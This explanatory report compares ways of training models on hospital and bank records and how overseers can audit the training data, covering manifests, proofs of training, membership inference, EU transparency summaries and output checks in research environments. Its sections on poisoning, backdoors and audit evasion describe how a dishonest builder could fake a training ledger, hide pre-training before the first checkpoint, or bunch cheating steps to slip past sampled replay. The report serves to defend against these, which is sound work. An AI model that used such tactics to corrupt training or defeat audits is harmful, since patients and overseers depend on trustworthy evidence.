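# Centralised and distributed training data and the monitoring of model misuse

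## Where training data sits and what overseers need to know

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs through many examples, known as the training data, and adjusts the parameters until the model's answers fit. A chatbot's training data may be public web pages. Models that detect disease or fraud are trained on hospital records or bank transactions, which their holders usually have legal or commercial reasons not to share.

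Model builders have three main ways to train on records from different holders. They can copy all the records into one store and train there, work inside a secure platform that the records should not leave, or leave every record with its holder and send out copies of the model to be trained there. People mostly debate this choice in terms of privacy, but it also determines much of what an overseer can find out later. An overseer is anyone entitled to check a model or its data from outside the team that built it, such as a data custodian, an auditor or a regulator.

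### One sepsis model, built three ways

Suppose three hospitals want a model that predicts sepsis, an extreme response to infection that can damage organs and kill within days. They hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patient records. They have a good reason not to train alone, because Düsing and Cimiano (2025), in *Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning*, cite earlier work showing that the average US hospital has too few records to train such a model reliably.

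The simplest plan is a central data lake, where many sources copy their data into one store run by one operator. Each hospital sends a copy of its records, the operator trains on all 10,000 with its own machines, and the operator holds the finished model. It also keeps the copies, and can later search them or train something else on them. This is the standard way to train a model, according to *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2023), produced by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) with NIST, the US standards institute. Its example is a group of banks that pool transactions to train a fraud detector. If an intruder breaks into the central server, or its owner is dishonest, every bank's data is exposed.

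A trusted research environment (TRE) also holds a copy of the records, but its users cannot take copies away. Approved people log in and analyse the data on the platform's own computers. The builders of the sepsis model would write their code and train the model inside the TRE. If they wanted to take the finished model away, the platform's staff would first carry out an output check, an inspection of any file before it may leave. Until the model is released, the platform's operator would have the only copy of it.

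The NHS calls these platforms secure data environments, and others call them data safe havens; the PHG Foundation's *The federation of trusted research environments for genomics and health* treats the names as near-synonyms. The UK government's *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022) made them the default route to NHS data for research. The operator controls who gets in, which data they can reach, what they do with it and what they take out. It must also approve anything brought in, including code and outside datasets, and be able to say who is using the data and why. The OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026) records that the service, a new government-owned company, relies on a national network of such platforms.

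Most British TREs organise their rules under the Five Safes. The framework began as a description of the Virtual Microdata Laboratory at the Office for National Statistics, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023), and the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* dates its spread among health TREs to 2020. The five are:

- Safe people: users have the training and the authority to handle the data.
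- Safe projects: the data's owners have approved the work as being for the public good.
- Safe settings: the platform itself prevents improper access.
- Safe data: the custodian has treated the records to protect confidentiality, for instance by removing names.
- Safe outputs: staff check that nothing taken away identifies anyone.

The last of these assumes that researchers leave with summary tables. A trained model with millions of parameters fits it awkwardly.

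Finally, federated learning moves no records. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to learn from what people type on their phones without uploading it. Each holder of data is a participant, and a coordinator combines what the participants learn. The coordinator sends the current model to all three hospitals. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a while, then sends back the resulting change to the parameters, called an update. The coordinator averages the updates into a new shared model and sends it out, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the coordinator has the finished model, and normally every hospital does too. *Federated learning*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, also describes a version with no coordinator, in which participants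 exchange their results directly.

### How federated averaging works

The usual rule for combining the hospitals' work is federated averaging, which Düsing and Cimiano call the most widely used method in the field. Each participant counts in proportion to its number of records:

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the value of a parameter after participant $k$ has trained, $n_k$ is the number of records that participant holds, and $N$ is the total. Take a single parameter, and say that the hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records arrive at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The shared value is

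$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.68.$$

A plain average would give 0.5, so the weighting has moved the result well towards the largest hospital's value. Sending updates gives the same result. If the parameter stood at 0.5 when the round began, the three updates are −0.3, −0.1 and +0.4, and their weighted sum of +0.18 brings the parameter to 0.68 again. Training a real model repeats this calculation for every parameter in every round. Düsing and Cimiano ran 50 rounds, with three passes over the local data in each.

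Averaging two neural networks often doesn't produce anything useful. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two was bad when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the coordinator sends every participant the same model at the start of each round.

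The formula is also vulnerable to false record counts, because the coordinator cannot see the records and, in the basic scheme, takes each $n_k$ on trust. If the smallest hospital claimed 9,000 records instead of 1,000, the shared value would fall from 0.68 to about 0.47, with no sign of error in the arithmetic.

In two hospital studies, federated models, which are trained without moving the records, were nearly as accurate as models trained on pooled records. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving*, trained a sepsis model both ways on 648 surgical patients from three Chinese hospitals. They scored each version by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random septic patient above a random patient without sepsis. The pooled version reached 0.90 and the federated one 0.89. Of the 57 septic patients in the test set,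 the pooled model caught 36 and the federated model 32, a gap too small to support a firm conclusion. Düsing and Cimiano had far more data, 28,610 patients across seven intensive care units. Their federated model beat the locally trained one in every unit and came close to the pooled one.

Neither result shows much about how well federated learning works between institutions that actually keep their records apart. All seven of Düsing and Cimiano's units belong to one American hospital, and the records came from one public dataset. Tian and colleagues needed all the records in one place to train the pooled model for comparison. The two studies do support the claim that averaging reduces accuracy only slightly, at least on this task.

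The three hospitals in the Chinese data contributed 371, 58 and 24 training records, so the largest carried 82% of the weight. All 24 patients from the smallest hospital had sepsis, so its copy of the model trained without any healthy patients, and its updates would presumably have looked strange. Anyone who can open the files would see why, but a coordinator looking only at parameters would have a hard time telling an honest but lopsided sample from tampering.

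### Location, control and visibility

The arrangements differ in where the data sits, who decides what happens to it, and who can read it. A single ranking from open to closed, with the data lake at one end and federated learning at the other, conflates these differences.

Even when data sits in one central store, the party storing it may not control it or be able to read it. The three hospitals could rent space from a cloud company and put all 10,000 records there, under a contract that gives the company no right to open the files. Control would then stay with the hospitals. Whether the company's engineers are able to open the files depends on who holds the encryption keys. If the hospitals keep the keys, the company cannot read the data it stores. The hospitals may even have the model trained in a protected area of the company's computers and rely on attestation, a signed statement from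 the hardware identifying exactly which program is running there.

The NHS Federated Data Platform is a current example of the opposite problem. Supplied by a consortium led by Palantir, a US data-analytics company, it provides a single view of datasets that hospitals already hold. Despite its name, it is for scheduling operations and managing waiting lists, not for training models by federated learning. Powell (2026), in *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains that the platform does not copy everything into one central database, and that each NHS trust is the data controller, the body legally in charge, for its own version. The platform therefore looks dispersed in both location and control. But in July 2026 NHS England admitted that a key data-protection document had misdescribed the supplier's access (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to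 patient data*). Palantir staff can see identifiable patient data in part of the platform. The admission came after the National Data Guardian, the statutory adviser on confidentiality in the health service, asked about it. Documents could similarly misdescribe who can see the data in any of the three arrangements.

Simon Thompson, co-director of the SAIL Databank in Wales, describes two British pilot projects as ways of working across several TREs at once. TELEPORT connects the national TREs of Scotland and Wales so that they look like a single database, and the researcher sees all the data, which Thompson calls "eyes on". In TRE-FX, the researcher sends a query to each TRE and sees only a description of the data and the checked results, which is "eyes off". Both are called federation, but an overseer with the researcher's access would see the data itself in TELEPORT and only the description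 and results in TRE-FX.

Federated learning is closer to "eyes off", but not perfectly. McMahan and colleagues noted that for a simple model based on word counts, a phone's update can reveal exactly which words its owner typed. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates, removes much of this risk. It also hides the individual updates from anyone who later wants to know which hospital sent what. Even without secure aggregation, McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates once the coordinator has applied them, which is sensible for privacy but discards evidence.

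### What counts as misuse

"Misuse" covers several wrongs, and protection against one may do nothing about the others.

One kind of misuse involves the records themselves, when somebody reads, copies or uses them for a purpose nobody approved. For example, the UK government's rules for secure data environments bar any access for marketing or insurance. Such misuse often involves no AI, just a person and a downloaded file. But a trained model can also reveal records. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this privacy compromise in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It includes membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in the training data. They warn that membership inference can work even on a model whose training kept the data confidential, so federated learning can't be relied on to prevent it.

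An attacker can also corrupt the training. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training records so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, relabelling septic patients as healthy would teach the model to miss similar cases. A subtler attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model passes its ordinary tests. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. They find model poisoning most prevalent in federated learning and in supply chains, where a supplier can tamper with a model before delivery. In federated learning, participants send in model updates, so a dishonest hospital can send false ones without altering its records.

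A finished model can also be used harmfully. An insurer that got hold of the sepsis model could run it on applicants and reject those at high risk, even if no records had leaked and the training was sound. For models that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues list misuse as a separate attacker's goal, in which people try to get round the limits that developers have set. Keeping the training data in three separate hospitals does not prevent such misuse.

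### The overseer's three questions

An overseer facing a finished model wants to know:

1. What was it trained on?
2. Did anyone poison the data?
3. Where did this output, or this leak, come from?

In a hospital system, the records custodian is usually the first to ask what data a model was trained on, because approval covers particular records for a particular project. A hospital buying a model from outside has to ask the supplier. The hospital's clinical safety and security staff have the most reason to worry about data poisoning, since a model that misses sepsis harms patients before anybody notices a pattern. After a leak, the custodian has to work out whose records got out and through whom. The data protection regulator may demand the same answers, and so may the National Data Guardian, as NHS England found.

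In a bank, the first questions typically come from the model-validation team, which works apart from the people who build the models, and later ones come from auditors and the financial supervisor. Poisoning is a more common worry here than in a hospital, because a fraud model learns partly from transactions made by criminals. They can influence its training by running harmless-looking payments through an account before the real theft. When several banks train a model together, each also has to consider whether the others' data is sound. If the model blocks an innocent customer's account, the complaints staff need to know which version was responsible and whose data led to the decision.

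Much of the official advice relies on assurances from the supplier. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends logging where data came from in a signed ledger that nobody can alter undetected. It also advises organisations that take in a large model trained by someone else to get assurances about its data sources and a certificate that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier can sign it in good faith after training on poisoned records that it never noticed. A supplier can also sign in bad faith without the buyer knowing. A training-data audit therefore needs evidence that the model's builder could not simply have made up.

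## Auditing the training data of a central data lake

A central data lake looks like the easiest place to get such evidence, because one operator has both the records and the model. But holding all the data makes an audit possible only if the operator's record of that data is complete, the record matches what the training run actually used, and the overseer is allowed to see it.

### Keeping a complete record

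Hospitals keep adding patients to the lake, correcting lab values and withdrawing records, so the 10,000 records used to train January's sepsis model may no longer exist in the same form by June. To reconstruct them, an operator needs the data's lineage, which traces each item back to its source and lists every change made to it, such as a conversion of units. The operator also needs versioned manifests, which list the exact files in a dataset on a given date. It writes a new manifest after each change instead of editing the old one.

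A thorough manifest includes a hash of every file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents by a fixed procedure. Changing one lab value produces a completely different hash, and with modern methods nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An overseer who received the hashes in January can recompute them in June and see which files have changed. Instead of sending 10,000 hashes, the operator can hash them in pairs and repeat the process on the results until only one hash is left, called the Merkle root. The root changes if any record changes. By giving it to the overseer before training starts, the operator commits to a dataset without showing any of it.

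*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, computes the root from a list of document IDs. If an ID is only a name, such as "patient 4411", somebody could rewrite that patient's record without changing the root. The scheme can detect such a change only if the IDs depend on the documents' contents.

Hashes also protect only what the manifest lists, and many datasets arrive with information missing. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used training datasets. If a hospital's export left out the field recording consent, hashing the export in the lake will not restore that field.

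Another gap appears when the builder fine-tunes somebody else's model, which means training it further. The lake's manifest may then list every sepsis record perfectly but contain nothing about the data behind the original model. Deletion is also a problem because, once a patient withdraws and the operator erases the record, nobody can train on it again to check the result, although the old hash still shows that the record existed. An operator who trains from scratch on a hospital-sized lake can probably meet the first premise with some discipline, but someone who builds a language model from scraped web pages on top of an older model probably can't.

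### Why a manifest does not prove what went into training

Even if the manifest is complete and the overseer has had the root since January, the builder could still train the sepsis model on those 10,000 records plus 2,000 from patients who had refused consent, or leave out the smallest hospital because its data was awkward. The manifest would look the same and every hash would match, because the manifest describes the files in a store and does not depend on the model's parameters.

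With the ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, the builder also commits to the starting and final parameters, and logs the training in a chain of entries where each hash depends on the one before. An auditor then checks that the document IDs give the committed root, that the chain is unbroken, that its two ends match the expected starting parameters and the released model, and that the recorded test results are consistent with the entries. None of these checks repeats any training, and a builder who invented a consistent ledger from the start would pass all four.

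The ledger does stop the builder from altering the record afterwards. This helps in the common case where nobody meant to deceive anyone at the time, and a dispute arises only when a patient complains two years later.

### Proofs of training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure by which a model builder convinces a verifier of which data produced a given set of parameters.

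The most direct audit is to train the model again. This is realistic for the sepsis model, since 10,000 records are few for machine learning, and an overseer with the data, the code and the random settings could rerun everything. Retraining a large language model would cost about as much as the original training, so most research in this area looks for ways to check only part of the run.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, describes an early method called proof-of-learning. The model's builder saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at intervals during training. The builder gives the verifier each checkpoint, along with a list of the data used to reach it and the other settings needed to continue training. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier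 accepts small differences, because different chips round numbers differently, but rejects large ones. Checking every interval between checkpoints would mean repeating the whole training run, so the verifier checks only some of them.

A dishonest builder could train on a private dataset before the first checkpoint, present the result as its random starting point, and then train honestly on the declared data while the verifier watches. Choi and colleagues counter this by requiring the builder to commit in advance to a random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so the verifier can regenerate the starting parameters.

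Their other check relies on the fact that a model does unusually well, for a short time, on examples it has just trained on. If the builder lists a batch of records for a segment of training and the checkpoint at the end of that segment doesn't do unusually well on them, the batch probably wasn't used. The two checks together caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning. But even if the checkpoint does unusually well on every declared record, the model may also have trained on undeclared ones. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested this kind of statistical check and found that it could not reliably detect added data, the case that worries a records custodian most.

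Liu and Sharma log every training step instead. Each entry holds condensed fingerprints of the parameters before and after the step and of the data in between, and each entry is chained to the last. A program running alongside the training picks steps at random, 1% of them in the experiments, and replays them to see whether the declared data really gives the recorded result. If it replays each step with probability $p$, and the builder cheated in $k$ steps, the chance of catching at least one is

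$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If the program checked 1% of training steps, it would catch a builder who cheated in 300 steps about 95% of the time, and one who cheated in 100 steps about 63% of the time. It would miss a single false step 99% of the time. In the experiments, the method caught nearly every attack large enough to poison a model by the standards of earlier research, but Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. By this formula, an attacker who concentrated it in a few steps would be much more likely to avoid detection.

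The method can also show that a given record was *not* used, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had listed as an unsolved problem. Custodians need this to confirm that a builder excluded patients who opted out. The method's weak point is that it requires trust in the logging program, which runs on the builder's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the builder can't forge its behaviour.

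Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that assumption. They prove cryptographically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing anything about its secret inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes how a system called ZkAudit uses them. The builder commits to the dataset and the model's parameters, and proves that training on that dataset produced those parameters. Auditors can later request any calculation on the committed data, such as a count of patients under 18, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. An overseer could then audit a lake without reading its records.

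The obstacle is the time needed to compute the proofs. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical with current techniques to prove the whole training of a large language model. They cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image classifier, so 10,000 steps would take more than three months. Akgül and colleagues' system would take two to four days for the same number of steps, because it proves only fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters.

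| System | Model | Cost | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Small image classifier | About 15 minutes per step | Training followed the declared procedure |
| Akgül and colleagues | Language models, LoRA fine-tuning only | 17 to 31 seconds per step; under 0.2 seconds to check | Fine-tuning used the committed data |
| Liu and Sharma | Language models up to 2 billion parameters | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory | Logged steps match the declared data, with 1% replayed |
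| Liang and colleagues | Language models up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations at the largest size | The finished model's score on text the auditor chose |

The system that Liang and colleagues built handles the largest model in the table, but its proof does not cover the training data. The builder commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the builder proves how well the model scores on it. An overseer offered a "proof of training" should ask whether it covers the training data or only the finished model's score.

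All the methods that cover training data share two limits. First, they work best when the data exists before training begins. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so the data is produced during training, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that the protocol of Choi and colleagues cannot handle that case. Second, they tie a model to particular files without checking that the contents are accurate. If a hospital mislabelled its septic patients as healthy, the hashes would still match and the proof would still be accepted.

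### Testing a model from outside

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator cooperates with the overseer. Operators have reasons to refuse, such as patient confidentiality and trade secrets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* predicts that commercial developers will hesitate to reveal training logs and parameters. The three hospitals could write a right of inspection into their contract with the lake's operator. A patient, or a hospital that suspects a stranger of using its data, has no such contract and may only be able to query the finished model.

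Membership inference is the main test available for auditing a model's training data. A model tends to make slightly smaller errors on records from its training set than on similar records outside it, and the crudest version of the test flags any record with an unusually small error. This can also flag records that are simply easy to predict, such as a textbook case of sepsis, even if the model was not trained on them. Stronger versions train a set of reference models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the suspect model resembles.

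*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) ran one of the strongest of these tests on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The test worked, but in practical settings its AUC for distinguishing training data from other data stayed below 0.7, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. It also required training many reference models, which few outsiders can afford.

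Some companies let users see only a model's text and not the probabilities behind it, which should make it even harder to test whether a record was in the training data. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier text-only tests based on small changes to the wording were close to guessing, except on computer code. On most kinds of text, a new method in the same paper did about as well as tests that use the probabilities, so hiding them protects a builder from scrutiny less than one might expect. If the builder will cooperate a little, the system of Liang and colleagues can prove what the model's error is on a single record the auditor chooses, so the auditor at least knows the number is genuine.

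How reliable a positive result is depends heavily on what share of the tested records were members, that is, part of the training set. Suppose a test flags 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. If half of 10,000 tested records were members, the test flags 500 of the 5,000 members and 50 of the 5,000 non-members, so 500 of its 550 flags (about 91%) are correct. If only one record in a hundred was a member, the same test, with the same error rates, flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 10 of its 109 flags (about 9%) are correct.

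If the test doesn't flag a record, the overseer learns almost nothing about whether it is a member. In the half-and-half case, 4,500 of the 9,450 unflagged records were members, or 48%, compared with 50% before the test.

The test is more useful to a hospital that suspects somebody of using its whole dataset. If the hospital with 3,000 records tests all of them, it should see about 30 flags if the builder used none of its records and about 300 if the builder used them all, and these results are easy to tell apart. But the hospital has to know that the 1% rate holds for its own patients, whose records may be flagged more often just because they are easy to predict. It can measure the rate only on similar records that the model cannot have seen. A lake operator could provide such records by keeping a random sample out of every training run.

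Akgül and colleagues cite research concluding that membership inference cannot reliably confirm or refute that a builder used a specific record. That seems right for one patient's record, but it is too pessimistic for a whole hospital's data if the hospital has a fair comparison group.

### What EU law makes providers publish

People outside the companies can also use the training data summaries required by the EU's AI Act. Anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, so the rule does not cover a hospital's sepsis predictor.

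Providers have to use a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It is coarse:

- For size, the provider ticks one of three bands. For text these are under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The largest dataset in the middle band is ten thousand times the size of the smallest.
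- The provider names a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- For data licensed from rightsholders, the provider discloses that it has such deals and whether they cover text, images, audio or video.
- For other private datasets, it gives names only if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- For scraped websites, it lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

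The provider doesn't have to disclose the exact mix of its training data. If a data broker had sold the provider a hospital's records, the summary might mention private text containing personal data, but a patient could not tell from it which hospital was involved.

The European Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets while helping people, especially copyright holders, exercise their rights. A newspaper may well find its domain on the list and learn what it needs. The summary is of little use for a training-data audit because it contains no hashes and no commitment that anyone could check against the model. Orr (2026) objects in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such summaries, which California also requires, do not reveal the practices and reasoning that shaped the data.

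Many providers were slow to publish even this much. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and scored all five on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency, and Microsoft's document got 33%. Providers should tick yes or no when asked whether the model used public datasets or scraped data, but Microsoft answered one such question with a statement that it follows the law on personal information. The scores measure only how well providers filled in the form, because Blankvoort and colleagues had no access to the training data and could not check whether the answers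 were true.

The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the rule took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

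Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form. Many developers had still disclosed little or nothing. A company that ignores a request receives a second one and then risks a fine. Failing to publish a proper summary can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December, no fines have been reported.

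The Office would not be auditing training data even if every provider complied. Under the Commission's notice, it checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, not whether particular content went into the model. An insider or a lawsuit is more likely to expose a false summary, and Mätzler notes that the Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports on an open letter from November asking the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare. The examples given are computing power and evaluation results, not training data.

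## Auditing models built inside trusted research environments

In a central data lake, the operator who trains the model usually also keeps the logs of its training. In a trusted research environment (TRE), researchers build the model, but the platform's operator supplies the data and keeps the logs, so they can't simply make up the evidence. The operator also approves every incoming file, so it can establish that the model learned from, at most, the records it supplied and any outside data it let in.

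### A sepsis project from application to exit

Suppose a university team wants to build the three hospitals' sepsis model inside a TRE. It applies to the custodian, stating which records it wants and why. If a committee approves the application, the operator normally lists the project in a public register. An overseer can later compare the finished model with what the custodian permitted. But a purpose such as "research into sepsis" could cover either a simple risk score or a large generative model, and the committee may have had only the risk score in mind.

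The operator then opens accounts for named people. Users typically agree not to identify anyone in the data and not to share their access, according to Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*. An overseer can tell from the list of accounts who was given access to the records, but not whether anyone shared a password.

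Next, the operator prepares an extract, here the 10,000 patient records with names and addresses removed. This extract is the most valuable evidence for a training-data audit, especially if the operator keeps a hashed manifest of it. But an auditor can't tell from it which records the team used. The team might have left out the smallest hospital's records because they were awkward to work with, and the extract would be the same. If several projects share one workspace, the team could also have trained on any of the other data in it.

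Some platforms keep detailed logs during research. Researchers who use OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing NHS records, can only send it queries and statistical models to run. *Factors associated with severe COVID-19 in immunocompromised subgroups in England* explains that the platform logs all database activity and releases only aggregate results. Such a log might show that a training script read the table of lab results at 14:05 and ran for six hours. The resulting model might have learned a general link between certain lab results and sepsis, or it might be able to reproduce one patient's results in order. The log would be the same in both cases because it records access to the data, not what the model learned.

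An operator could narrow the gap by also keeping the code, random seed and some checkpoints, then repeating parts of the training. The methods for proving what went into a model suit a TRE better than a data lake. Liu and Sharma's logging program, for example, would run on the operator's machines instead of the builder's. However, the Five Safes do not require anything like this.

When a team wants to take something out of the environment, it files a request and the platform's staff carry out an output check. The staff can keep a copy of whatever they release and record who approved it. If a model file later appears on a public website, the operator can compare hashes to find out whether it is the released file. These records cover only what went through the output check, so they don't help if someone copied a number off the screen by hand.

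### Why a trained model is hard to check

Output checking works well for tables. If a table shows that two women over 90 at the smallest hospital had sepsis, a checker can see the problem and merge the row with another. Preen and Smith (2025) describe the usual rules in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*. Each cell of a table must cover a minimum number of people. A table also shouldn't reveal something about everybody in a group, as it would if all the patients in one row had the same diagnosis. A regression, which is a formula that gives each input a weight, must be fitted to at least 10 more records than it has parameters.

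A sepsis regression with 20 parameters fitted to 10,000 records easily passes this last test, but a neural network with a million parameters fails it. Most modern models would also fail if checkers applied the rule as it stands.

Some kinds of model contain patient records. A nearest-neighbour model predicts a patient's risk by looking up the most similar past patients, so the model file has to include those patients' data. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 70. If it keeps splitting until each final group holds one person, it is equivalent to a table with one person in each cell. In a neural network, traces of the patient data are spread across the parameters, and nobody can find them by reading the file. Jefferson and colleagues warn that a checker can't conclude a model is safe just because they see nothing revealing in it.

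They also refer to interviews with 14 British TREs and 6 abroad. None of these TREs had a mature process for checking AI models before release, and they relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate. Few TREs supported machine learning at all at the time. In 2022 Smith and Preen's group still described researchers' inability to export trained models as a general problem, because other scientists could not reproduce the results.

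### GRAIMATTER and SACRO-ML

In September 2022 a British project called GRAIMATTER, led by Jefferson, published recommendations for TREs on releasing trained models, covering legal, ethical and technical controls. GRAIMATTER also helped fund SACRO-ML, a free software package that Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. The package assesses the risk of release both before and after a model is trained.

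Before training, the software checks the settings a researcher has chosen. For a decision tree, one setting fixes the smallest number of patients allowed in a final group, and the usual default is one. The TRE writes its own limits into a file that researchers can't edit, and the software warns anyone who goes past them. Where possible, it also switches on differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. The software also detects when a researcher alters the settings afterwards without retraining, so that the file no longer matches the model.

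These early warnings require little computation, and Preen and Smith found that they work surprisingly well. They tested many combinations of settings for tree-based models, and the riskiest combinations on one dataset tended to be the riskiest on others. The risky models were also no more accurate than the rest, so a team can often avoid them without losing accuracy.

After a model is trained, SACRO-ML runs attacks on it. One is the strong form of membership inference that relies on reference models. Researchers may invent better attacks after the model has left the research environment and cannot be recalled, so SACRO-ML also runs a worst-case version. In this version, the simulated attacker already knows which records were in the training set and uses the model's outputs to learn how to distinguish them from other records. No real attacker would have this knowledge, so the result is meant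 as an upper bound on the risk.

Another attack hides one field in a patient's record, such as whether the patient has diabetes, tries every possible value, and guesses the one that makes the model most confident. It does this for patients inside and outside the training set. Suppose it guesses correctly for 12% of the training patients and 8% of the others. The 8% reflects what anyone could work out from general medical patterns. The ratio of 12% to 8% is 1.5, and because this is above 1, the model is leaking something about the people it was trained on.

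Smith and colleagues criticise much of the research on privacy for reporting the average success of attacks. A custodian has promised confidentiality to each patient, and an attack that exposes 10 of 10,000 patients still breaks that promise, so a checker needs to look at the records for which the attack's confidence is highest.

A failed attack does not show that a model is safe, since another attack might succeed. Preen and Smith say that their checks, which need little computation, can likewise give good grounds for refusing release but can't certify that a model is safe. The membership attack also typically requires training 50 to 100 reference models, which is manageable for a decision tree but infeasible for a model that took days or weeks to train.

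### Testing health-record models for memorised patients

Large models of health records need a less demanding test. These models learn to predict the next event in a patient's history from a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, drugs and test results. Somebody who knows part of a patient's history could enter it and see whether the model supplies the rest. But if the model correctly predicts insulin after a diagnosis of diabetes, it may only have learned that insulin is a common treatment for diabetes, rather than memorised that patient's record.

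In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They trained a 49.5-million-parameter model on data from 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public American hospital dataset, and ran three tests. Each compared patients in the training set with similar patients outside it.

1. They gave the model up to 400 events or parts of events from a patient's history and asked for the next 100. It did better with more context for both groups. With 320 or more, it was ahead on the training patients by only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.
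2. They took 300 patients with a diagnosis of depression from each group and gave the model just enough history to single out each one, leaving the diagnosis out. At the best stage of training, 16.4% of its continuations for training patients included depression, against 16.8% for the unseen patients. The difference is well within chance.
3. They trained a second copy of the model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. Such planted labels are called canaries. No medical knowledge can help to predict a random label, so a model that gets it right more than half the time must have memorised something about individuals.

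The canaries gave the clearest sign of memorisation. For training patients, the AUC for recovering the label rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the best stage, while for unseen patients it stayed at about 0.5, the level of guessing. The model gave a probability above 55% to the correct label for 30,529 training patients and to the wrong label for 22,311, a difference of about 8,200, or 3.6% of the training set. But it rarely gave either label a high probability. At a threshold of 75%, only one patient remained in each group.

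To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, Stibbe and colleagues also trained a model for far too long on data from just 1,000 patients. The AUC for its canaries was 1.000, so the weak result for the full model is unlikely to mean that the test missed strong memorisation. This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to train on hospital records.

The audit does not establish that any particular model is safe. The depression test would miss diagnoses that come late in a long history, because the model generated at most 1,000 further codes. The canaries measure how well a model memorises a random label, which may differ from how well it memorises a diagnosis. The audit applies to the copy containing the canaries, although the two copies performed almost equally well on medical predictions. A model for a whole country would be trained on far more patients, but it might also have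 many more parameters, and Preen and Smith cite research finding that larger networks tend to leak more information.

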